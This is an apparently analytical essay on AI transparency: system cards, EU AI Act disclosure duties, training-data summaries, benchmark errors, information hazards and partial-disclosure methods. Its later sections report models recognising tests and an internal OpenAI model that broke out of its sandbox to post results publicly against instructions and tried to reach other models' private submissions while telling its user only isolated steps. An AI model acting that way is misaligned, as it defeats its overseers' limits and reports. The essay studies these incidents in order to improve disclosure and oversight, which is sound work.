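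A system card covers more of what the customer will use. Sidhpurwala and colleagues divide its contents into four kinds: what the system is for, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations and biases. They consider the limitations the most useful part for customers, who can add a control wherever the system is weak. For example, if the system draws on a database last updated in spring, staff can check its answers on anything that has changed since then. They also propose giving each safety fault an identifying number, like the numbers security teams already use for software flaws. A customer could then look up whether a fault affects the version it uses.

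Developers document their AI systems in different formats. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards about their models, Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" on its Copilot products, and Meta has published 22 shorter cards that explain systems such as Instagram's ranking to ordinary users. None of these documents can describe the new system a customer creates by adding its own instructions, data and filters, so whoever assembles that system has to test it.

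Customers also need to notice when the underlying model changes. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached users within two days, so a business that relied on ChatGPT could have received different answers without changing anything itself. A fixed version name, advance notice of changes and a withdrawal date would help customers plan. Formal documents don't always mark a change. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, covers Astra and all later releases in the model's life. A careful customer will keep its own set of examples and rerun them regularly, even when the supplier has announced no change.

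### What EU law obliges model makers to hand over

The EU's AI Act covers two transfers of information. The first is from the maker of a general-purpose model to "downstream providers", the act's term for downstream developers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, these businesses need to understand the model to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties.

Annex XII of the act lists the minimum they should get. As Prighter's *Annex XII* reproduces it, the list begins with a general description of the model:

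- the tasks it is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how it works with outside hardware and software
- the relevant software versions

None of these five items is a test result, so a business that wants to know how often the model makes mistakes has to ask the developer or measure it itself.

If a developer withholds required information, a downstream provider can complain to the Commission. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a well-supported complaint can give officials grounds to investigate, though it doesn't decide whether the developer broke the law. Small businesses may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

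Information also passes from the maker of a finished system to the organisation that uses it. The EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover matters such as the system's purpose, its accuracy and limits, foreseeable misuse and the human oversight it needs. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 13*, the information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and understandable to the organisation using the system.

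This duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Until then, customers depend largely on what they can negotiate.

### A hospital choosing a model for patient notes

Suppose a hospital wants a tool to condense each patient's record into half a page for the next doctor. It can buy a finished product or build its own on a general-purpose model. If it builds its own, it becomes a downstream provider and can ask for the Annex XII information. If it buys one, it will get Article 13 instructions only if the law classes the product as high-risk, which depends on its purpose and whether it counts as part of a regulated medical device.

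The table lists what the hospital needs in either case.

| Information | Why it matters | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| How often summaries omit or invent facts, on notes like the hospital's own | A missing allergy is far more dangerous than a clumsy sentence | The seller's tests, then the hospital's trial |
| The longest record the system can read, and what it does with a longer one | It might silently drop the most recent entries | Technical documentation |
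| Whether the use policy allows clinical work | The hospital could breach its contract | Annex XII information or the contract |
| What the supplier stores and whether it trains on it | Patient notes are confidential | The contract |
| Version, notice of changes and withdrawal date | A new model needs a new trial | The contract |
| Who answers questions and corrects faults | Staff will find errors that the trial missed | The contract |

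The hospital can ignore scores in mathematics and coding, the amount of computing power used in training, and tests of whether the model helps people make weapons. Those last tests matter to governments, but they don't show whether a summary will mention an allergy. The hospital should still read parts of the safety chapter, because system cards often report how well a model resists prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. This matters if the tool will read letters from outside the hospital.

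The hospital also has to decide how large a trial to run. Suppose staff check 300 summaries and find no serious omissions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. A hospital that produces 2,000 summaries a week could still have up to 20 serious omissions in them. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries with no serious omissions. Both figures assume that the sample is typical and that the checkers notice every omission, so doctors would need to keep checking summaries after the trial.

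Terms for business customers can differ from those for consumers. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI says it may train on the conversations of individuals using products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. A doctor who pastes notes into a personal account might therefore be sharing them for training. The hospital needs to know whether its own contract allows training, and its staff need to know not to use personal accounts.

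### Notices to users

People who use an AI product need to know that they are dealing with AI, what it does badly and where to report a fault. The EU now requires the first of these. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated. Companies must also label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on content that AI has made or altered.

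Telling people what the product does badly is harder. *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI* (Krook, Winter and colleagues, 2024) offers advice to small and medium-sized firms, based on workshops in Britain and Belgium. One of its examples is a newsletter of political news that AI compiles, sometimes inaccurately. A simple label could ask readers to check everything, but Krook and colleagues prefer separate labels for items that an editor has reviewed or fully verified, so that readers know which ones to check.

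The right amount of detail depends on the user. One workshop participant said that "assisted by AI" would not be enough for a doctor whose software suggests that a patient has cancer, because the doctor needs to know why. Another warned that a complicated explanation could be counterproductive for someone who only wants to know why a bank refused a loan.

The workshops gathered informed opinions and didn't measure whether people read notices or act on them. Many readers did not understand the food labels and chemical safety sheets that Fung and colleagues studied, which is a reason for caution. A standing warning that "AI can make mistakes" may do worse, since it appears whether the answer is right or wrong. By analogy with restaurant grades posted on the door, a warning beside a doubtful answer should work better than one at the bottom of every page, but that would need testing.

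Some people can't act on a warning even if they understand it. Krook and colleagues describe a government system that sorts job seekers into categories that determine how much support they get. A disclaimer that the system makes mistakes is little use to someone who depends on the result, so Krook and colleagues also recommend giving people a way to complain and appeal.

EU residents can report suspected violations of the AI Act to the AI Office in any official EU language. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they must identify themselves, describe the incident and name the country where it happened. The office gives each complaint a reference number and may pass it to a national authority. This may be a good way to report a chatbot that pretends to be a person, but the product's support team, if it has one, is likely to deal with a wrong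 answer faster.

### Materiality and investors

Investors want to know how AI could affect a company's earnings and who in the company is responsible for AI. Financial reporting standards use materiality to determine what belongs in a report. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's main readers.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft the non-profit published for testing in July, apply this idea to AI. They distinguish financial materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from impact materiality, which concerns effects on people, society and the environment. If the firm selling the hospital's summariser depends on one model supplier for 60% of its revenue, that dependence is financially material, because a price rise or a shutdown like the 19-day one that affected Anthropic's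 customers would hurt the firm's earnings. If the tool omits more facts from the notes of patients who speak little English, the cost to the firm might be small, but the harm would be material to patients' groups. Partnership on AI adds that the two kinds of materiality are connected, since a company that harms people may eventually lose customers or face lawsuits.

The draft groups its recommendations under four headings that existing reporting standards already use.

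| Heading | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Governance | Which board members oversee AI, what expertise they have and what information reaches them |
| Strategy | The share of revenue from high-risk uses, and how contracts divide liability between suppliers and customers |
| Managing impacts, risks and opportunities | What triggers the attention of the board, action by executives or a public disclosure |
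| Metrics and targets | How the company checks that its approach works |

Partnership on AI advises companies to leave out immaterial details, even if an existing reporting standard lists them, and does not propose a new standard. It expects few readers to find long descriptions of internal structures useful. Readers may learn more from whether executives' pay or performance reviews depend on AI results than from a chart of committees.

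Wallace is Partnership on AI's head of corporate governance and Allison-Hope has the organization as a client, so both have an interest in the draft. They argue, mostly rightly, that benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to investors, but a result can become material through its consequences. If a model reaches a capability threshold and the company has to delay its release, investors need to know about the delay and its likely cost, but not the number of questions in the test.

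Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 company filings that mentioned AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. The filings were 8-Ks, which listed companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, when something important happens. Companies also use 8-Ks to circulate press releases, which may explain part of the positive tone. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to clarify what counts as a material AI risk and to create a dedicated category for reporting AI incidents.

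In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report any material effects on their operations and consumers. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) reported that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, and another commissioner saw no need for specific guidance. For Atkins, the question is whether existing rules already give investors the material information. In principle they should, because a risk can be material whether or not AI causes it. But the committee found current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", and investors can't easily compare two companies if each uses its own definition of AI.

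### Evidence of effects on people

Campaign groups, journalists and academics need to know how a model affects people once it is in use. Partnership on AI looked for evidence of this in its 2026 review of developers. According to AIhub, the review also covered whether developers support research on their models' social effects.

A detailed case can be more useful to these groups than a score. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which described a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. A human rights group could use that case to start its own inquiry. But Anthropic wrote the report mainly for governments, security teams and other developers. It also chose which cases to include, so readers can't use the report to estimate how common such misuse is.

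### Training-data summaries

Authors, publishers and privacy groups want to know what data developers used to train their models. Under the AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content, using the Commission's template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The duty began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Makers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

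At first the leading companies did not comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported in March that they had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They reviewed five from other developers, and all passed except Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. The researchers suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement, and pointed out that small teams had managed to produce summaries.

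OpenAI, Google and xAI have all published summaries since then. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which produced the March finding, has kept a count of them.

| Date in 2026 | Summaries | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 5 reviewed | No count, but none found from OpenAI, Google or xAI |
| 7 August | 39 found | 20 |
| 2 December | 80 found | 46 |

The August figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and the December ones from its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Much of the rise came around the start of enforcement, which suggests that the threat of fines mattered. The number of missing summaries rose too, probably because companies kept releasing models and the researchers kept searching. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Developers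 may argue that one summary covers several related models, and the lab may have overlooked some summaries, since it found many hard to locate.

The list of missing summaries includes four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM ranked first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can rank highly for transparency and still appear to have missed a specific legal duty.

In August the Commission used its new powers over model makers for the first time, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published nothing. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on the 26th.

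The larger problem now is what the summaries contain. The lab grades each one for transparency and usefulness, and had graded 64 by December. The best marks went to smaller or publicly minded developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every OpenAI summary it had graded got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades reflect the lab's own standards, and the Commission may judge compliance differently.

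A publisher can't tell from OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra whether the model was trained on its articles. OpenAI reports that it used more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names GPTBot, the program it uses to collect web pages, so a publisher can block it in future. But where the template calls for the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources". It also says that it used text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version.

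In August the lab found that no developer had named the sites it crawled. The European Federation of Journalists had complained in 2025, when the Commission published the template, that it required too little. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to be vague, and those that scored well may have less to fear from rivals and lawsuits.

Rights holders also have fewer ways to complain than customers do. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover model makers' duties, its channel for downstream providers is open only to businesses that build on a model, and its whistleblower tool is for people with inside knowledge. An author who finds that a model's training-data summary is missing or useless therefore cannot use any of the three to complain about it.

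### Whether more documents mean less understanding

Some people object that companies already publish more than anyone can absorb. Partnership on AI itself warns that long disclosures can obscure the information that matters. Winecoff and Bogen note that technical reports on models such as GPT-4 can exceed 50 dense pages, which suits researchers but may be inaccessible to other readers. One study in their review found that designers often preferred to talk to data scientists rather than rely on documentation alone.

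But the same research doesn't show that people understand more when they have less to read. In the study where staff with a dataset's documentation raised more ethical concerns, those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them. The documentation seems to have worked partly as a reminder, and a short reminder might have worked just as well. Shortening model cards also wouldn't fix their errors and omissions. Many public cards leave out what a customer would look for first, including the model's limitations and unsuitable uses, and some give the wrong licence.

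The objection applies more strongly to giving every audience the same document. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that no single form can serve everyone equally well. A company could instead keep one detailed record and draw short versions from it, much as Evaluation Cards shows readers a summary before the technical view. The company would then have to keep several documents up to date and would have more chances to leave out something awkward, so each short version should link to the full record.

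Even a good document leaves some questions unanswered, and a customer usually can't ask the people who built the model. The hospital could ask the supplier to name someone who will answer its questions, and the contract could set a deadline for replies.

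## How disclosure can do harm, and how the harm is limited

A supplier that answers a hospital's questions in private knows who will read the answers. Once a company publishes something, competitors, lawyers and would-be attackers can read it too, and developers may collect it as training data for their next models. These readers create different risks, and a remedy for one may not reduce another.

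### Contamination in a public test

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI reported its models' scores on the benchmark until February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests were faulty.

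OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem description never explicitly asked for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, OpenAI checked the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems the models had seen.

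To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One test rejected any fix that lacked a function with a particular name, although the problem description never mentioned the name. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with. But 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

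The two faults made each other worse. A model that had not been trained on a problem could write a good fix and still fail a faulty test, while a model that had memorized the original fix would pass. Part of any difference between two models' scores might therefore reflect what was in their training data.

Publication helped to spoil this benchmark, but it also made the audit possible. OpenAI did not create the original SWE-bench, but it could review 1,699 of the problems in 2024 and select the best 500 because they were public. In 2026 it could publish faulty tests beside the problem descriptions, so any programmer can check its criticism. Secrecy would not have prevented all the contamination, since the bug fixes and release notes were online before anyone made a benchmark from them.

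### Errors in a private test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps private almost all the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

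Epoch AI had given a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second review and found that about one in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The earlier reviewers probably had enough expertise but missed small slips in long calculations, though the earlier sample may also have come from a better part of the set.

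*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that after the corrections, models scored higher across the board and their ranking stayed much the same. The errors had therefore made every model look weaker than it was. That matters little to someone who only wants to know which model is best at mathematics, but in a test for dangerous abilities, the same kind of error could keep a model below a threshold it should have crossed.

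The two percentages don't show that public tests contain more errors than private ones, because OpenAI's figure comes from a selection of difficult problems and Epoch's from a whole benchmark, and the two teams used different methods on different subjects. The dates are more informative. OpenAI published its audit 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch revised FrontierMath 19 months after announcing it. Each organisation audited the test it had assembled. Publication did not lead to a much faster audit, and FrontierMath had a bad answer key despite its secrecy. But because SWE-bench Verified is public, readers can check OpenAI's audit, whereas readers of Epoch's changelog mostly have to take Epoch's word for what was wrong.

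### Tests that models recognise

A published description of a test can weaken it even without revealing any answers. Developers train models on large collections of web pages, which may include research papers about tests, sample prompts from model reports, test code and discussions of all these. A model trained on such pages may learn what tests tend to look like, and could then recognise a new one even if it has never seen the questions. Replacing the questions, the usual remedy for contamination, wouldn't help if the new ones were in the same style.

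Researchers have measured how well models recognise tests, but not how much of that ability comes from published descriptions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

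These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. During a task, a model may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and carry on as before. In a study of 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to behave differently in it can diverge considerably. Yet a model's suspicion alone can make a result unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

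Published descriptions of tests are only one possible reason that models recognise them. Test scenarios often have tidy wording and convenient clues that real work lacks, and a model may have seen similar exercises in training. To separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same data, except with descriptions of tests removed for one copy, and compare how well the two recognise tests. Until someone does this, the risk that publication helps models recognise tests is a reason to keep the wording of scenarios private, but a poor reason to withhold a test's purpose, scoring or results. Li and colleagues published their transcripts, which could also end up in training data, but designed the benchmark so that others can substitute new ones.

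### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that true information, once published, helps someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples for chemical and biological tests: how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A test's marking guide may be more dangerous than its questions, because if the test closely resembles the real task, a full list of what a good answer must contain amounts to a set of instructions. McCaslin and colleagues also mention attention hazards, which arise when publication points people towards a dangerous idea they might not have considered.

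Publishing a cyber test could also help attackers if the test uses a flaw in real software that nobody has fixed. Once the software's maker has issued a fix and users have installed it, the same details are much less dangerous and may help defenders. A method for making a pathogen more harmful has no equivalent fix, so a developer usually can't make its details safe to publish by waiting.

Even for biological tests, a company can publish most of what the STREAM standard calls for, including the threat, the number of questions, the scores and the safeguards in place. The standard's sample question, about modifying a pathogen, withholds the pathogen's name and more than 1,000 words of the answer, but it shows that the question requires a detailed plan and is close to the middle of the test in difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with companies'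 testing, then changed or dropped any criterion these advisers considered sensitive. A company therefore has a weak case if it cites security to explain a missing confidence interval or question count.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

Disclosure can also harm the company that makes it. A competitor may copy the prompting methods that brought out a model's best performance. A plaintiff may use a test result to show that the company knew about a danger, as California did when it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Staff also have to spend time writing reports, often just before a launch.

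A company can avoid these harms most easily if it has no result to report. A reporting duty might therefore lead it to drop a test, choose an easier one or discuss bad results by telephone rather than in writing. It can drop a test only if the law lets it decide whether to test. Under California's SB 53, a company that leaves a risk out of its own safety framework has less to disclose about that risk. The EU's AI Act requires tests for models with systemic risk, but a company could still choose weak ones.

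It is plausible that companies test less in private when they must report more, but this argument rests on incentives. Reuel, Wan, Reed and their colleagues all studied published information, so they can't show whether this happens. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found few published risk results, but that doesn't settle the question either, because companies may have run the tests and kept the results private. People do sometimes change the activity they have to report on. Some heart surgeons took on healthier patients once their results became public, and a company's staff could likewise change which tests they run.

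Secrecy can also do harm. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, while patients kept taking a drug that put their hearts at risk. AI companies also have reasons to test regardless of any reporting rule, since they need to find faults before their customers do.

The workload may be smaller than companies fear. McCaslin and colleagues tried to write a standard that wouldn't require much more effort than a rigorous test already takes. When they wrote sample answers, many of the criteria needed only a few sentences. They also suggest that an outside firm that ran a test should fill in the parts it knows best. But because they drafted the standard themselves, a timed trial by a developer's own staff would be stronger evidence.

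California could start to measure whether disclosure deters companies from testing, because its Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. Officials could count the kinds of test each company describes and see whether the number falls. But they have no comparable figures from before the law took effect, and a long list of tests may include many weak ones.

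### Ways to disclose part of a test

Developers and evaluators have five main ways to give readers some of the benefits of disclosure while limiting the harm.

| Method | Harm it reduces | What it still hides |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with an attestation | Information hazards and loss of trade secrets | The withheld detail, and how carefully the outside party checked it |
| One sample item | Contamination and most information hazards | The range and accuracy of the other items |
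| Private test held by a third party | Contamination | The items, and any errors in them |
| Delayed publication | Contamination before the test, and attacks on software awaiting repair | Everything withheld, until the release date |
| Hash of the test plan | Exposure of a plan that must stay secret until testing ends | The plan, until its owner publishes it |

An attestation is a signed statement by an outside party that it has seen withheld evidence and that the evidence supports the published claim. Under STREAM, a company removes the sensitive detail from its report and gives that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The body examines it, and the company includes the body's statement in the report. If the body says only that it has read the full results, readers learn only that the results exist. They learn much more if the body recalculated the score from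 the full set of answers and got the same figure.

A sample test item is easier to produce, but none of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded included one. A company that publishes one should black out any hazardous parts and stop using the item for scoring. Readers can see from one item what kind of test the company ran, but they can tell little about how many of the other items are wrong.

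Publishing a dozen items does much better, at least in principle. Epoch has made 12 FrontierMath problems public. If 42% of a test's items are faulty, the chance that 12 random ones are all sound is 0.58^12, or about one in 700. If only 5% are faulty, it is 0.95^12, or about 54%. A careful check of 12 random problems would almost certainly have exposed the higher error rate. In practice, people may choose public samples with special care, and Epoch's second reviews show that experts can miss most of the faults in a random sample.

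A benchmark withheld from the public may still be visible to a developer whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see both the problems and the solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch holds back. At the most difficult level, *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch held out the other 20. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the problems. The held-out problems give outsiders a partial check, because a much higher score on the problems OpenAI could see would be a warning sign. But with only 20 held-out problems, chance could easily hide or create a modest gap.

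*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, organised by mathematicians, that used ten problems its contributors had solved in their own research but not yet published. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI service that kept data, and not to work for AI companies during the project. The organisers ran four AI systems on computers they controlled, so that they knew exactly which prompts each system received. About 30 experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. On 10 June 2026 the organisers published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the experts' reports and the logs.

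During the test, the systems still had to send the problems to AI companies' servers, so the organisers relied on nobody there using them. The method is also expensive, because the ten problems are now public and the next round needs new ones and more experts. The organisers accepted only systems that used publicly available models, so a government or company would have to adapt the rules to test a model before its release.

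The first round of the same project, which *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) announced that February, shows how delayed publication works. The mathematicians published ten questions with encrypted answers, then released the answers about a week later. Anyone could examine the questions and try to answer them, but the mathematicians did not formally grade the attempts or check how much human help each system had received. In the second round, they gave up public participation and ran the tests themselves so that they could vouch for the results.

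Some tests can stay public because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, and models must answer in a form that a computer can check. Once somebody solves a problem, the solution may enter the training data of later models, so Epoch avoids linking to most solutions. It made an exception for the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, which solved many of the problems at once.

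A hash serves a different purpose, which is to prove later that a plan existed and that nobody has changed it. A company could use one as follows:

1. It writes down the tests it will run, the settings and the scores that would worry it, and adds a long random string to the end of the file.
2. It runs the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters.
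3. It publishes the code, with the date, before testing begins.
4. After testing, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the same function on it and see whether the codes match.

The random string stops people from guessing the contents. Without it, if the file held only a whole-number threshold from 0% to 100%, an outsider could calculate the codes for all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The random string doesn't stop a company from publishing codes for ten plans with ten different thresholds and later revealing only the most convenient one, or none of them. An outside body that keeps a numbered register of the codes and a copy of each plan would make both tricks harder. Even then, a matching code shows only that the plan is unchanged, not that it is a good one.

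Hashes could also make redactions easier to check. If a company published a hash of the full text along with the redacted version, an investigator who later obtained the unredacted copy that SB 53 requires the company to keep could confirm that nobody had edited it since.

### Who decides that a redaction is justified

In most of these arrangements, as under SB 53, the company first decides what to withhold. STREAM lets a developer provide an attestation in place of any detail it reasonably believes the public should not see. An outside body can confirm what a hidden passage contains without considering whether the company needed to hide it.

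Companies and the public often share an interest in keeping dangerous information secret, since no developer wants to publish a recipe for a pathogen. Their interests diverge on embarrassing results and on facts about the company itself. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have told them more. Disclosing the funding would not have leaked any of the benchmark's problems.

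Biosecurity or cybersecurity specialists, in most cases at a government institute, are probably the best judges of information hazards, because they know what is already public and what an attacker still lacks. But officials tend to keep too much secret, as with the unpublished US framework for early access to models. For trade secrets, the company knows the commercial value of a detail but has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. An independent evaluator who has seen the text can better judge whether readers need the detail, as METR did for Anthropic, though METR could not overrule the company.

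Many redactions remove a whole passage to protect one detail, so a reviewer with the power to require a summary of the redacted text would often settle disputes over redactions. A company could withhold the name of a pathogen and still report that the model answered 40 of 50 questions correctly, or conceal a training method and still report that the method changed between two versions of the model. If the company and the reviewer can't agree on a summary, the report could record the disagreement so that readers know which gap to ask the regulator about.

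## Which disclosure suits which actor at each stage

A company that redacts a hazardous detail from a report must still decide who may see that detail, and who should get the rest of the report and when. A government scientist may need the redacted passage, while a hospital may only need to know that the model refuses some biology questions. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about who should get which information, and no law settles the whole question.

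### Four tests for an item of information

Four questions make their positions easier to compare. No regulator or standards body has adopted them as a test, and they don't always give a clear answer.

1. Does the recipient face a decision that this information could change?
2. Can the recipient understand it, alone or with a specialist's help?
3. Will it arrive while the recipient can still act?
4. What harm follows if it leaks?

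The first three adapt the conditions under which Fung and colleagues found that people use disclosed facts. The fourth matters more for AI than for restaurants, because a full account of some tests would help an attacker.

If a test measures whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, a government biosecurity specialist could use the marking guide to judge whether the test is realistic, but very few other people should have it. Anyone who reads the score can be told how many questions the test has. Because the four disclosure questions apply to each item of information separately, one document will often contain items for several audiences.

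A weakness of the first question is that nobody can list in advance every decision a fact might affect. Human rights groups, for example, were not the main audience for Anthropic's report on surveillance in Mali. So if a leak would do little harm, the lack of an obvious reader is a poor reason for secrecy. A company that answers the four questions about its own information also has an interest in the answers.

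### Planning and training

During planning, the developer decides which tests to run and which results would worry it, although there is no model to test yet. Ziosi and colleagues note that this stage also determines which harms the company emphasises and which groups it consults. An outside evaluator who sees the plan can object to a weak threshold while it is still easy to change. Governments can use advance notice to find specialists, and developers must already give notice when they learn that a model will pass the EU's computing threshold. Customers have nothing to decide yet. Rival developers might use a company's plans to speed up their own, or to coordinate with it in ways that competition law forbids.

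Training has a few natural points at which developers can disclose information. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to repeat their most important risk checks whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage or investment. At those points, the company has new results and can still change course.

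In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report such information to the federal government. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the reports would have covered development activity, large computing clusters, cybersecurity and red-teaming results. Officials would need to read early results with care, because a half-trained model that already helps with a cyberattack will probably still do so when finished, but a low score is weak evidence of what the model will do after more training.

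### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Reports tied to a release miss what happens while only the developer's staff are using a model. That period may last months, and a company may never release some models. Internal use can also affect others outside the company. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

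OpenAI had described one such case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone on difficult problems for long periods, and a limited internal trial exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and had restored limited access by the time it published the account.

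The Indian Express's *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes two of the failures. In the first, the model found a faster method while working on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Researchers told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for posting on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent more than an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In the second, it learned that other models had solved a problem and tried to access their private submissions, mentioning only isolated steps of the attempt to the user.

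NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes OpenAI as explaining that earlier models would stop at such a barrier and go back to the user. Tests designed around short answers could easily miss the new behaviour, because each step might look harmless alone. OpenAI responded by building new tests from the incidents, training the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and adding a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. OpenAI reported that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though this is the company's own assessment.

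The company didn't know about these failures before the trial, so no report written by then could have warned anyone about them. The useful information appeared during internal use, and other developers about to give similar models long tasks could have used it soonest. It would have been enough to send them a short notice that this model looks for a way out when the sandbox blocks it, with advice to check whole sequences of actions. A leak of that notice would have done little harm once OpenAI had fixed the weakness. Anthropic's quick search of its records later that month suggests that developers can act on such a notice.

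Officials had less to decide at that point, but they would have needed the notice if the model had entered someone else's system. The public could reasonably wait for the July account. California's regular summaries of internal risk assessments might eventually have included the problem, but a company that files every three months could put a model into use the day after one filing and leave officials uninformed until the next.

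### Reporting how AI builds AI

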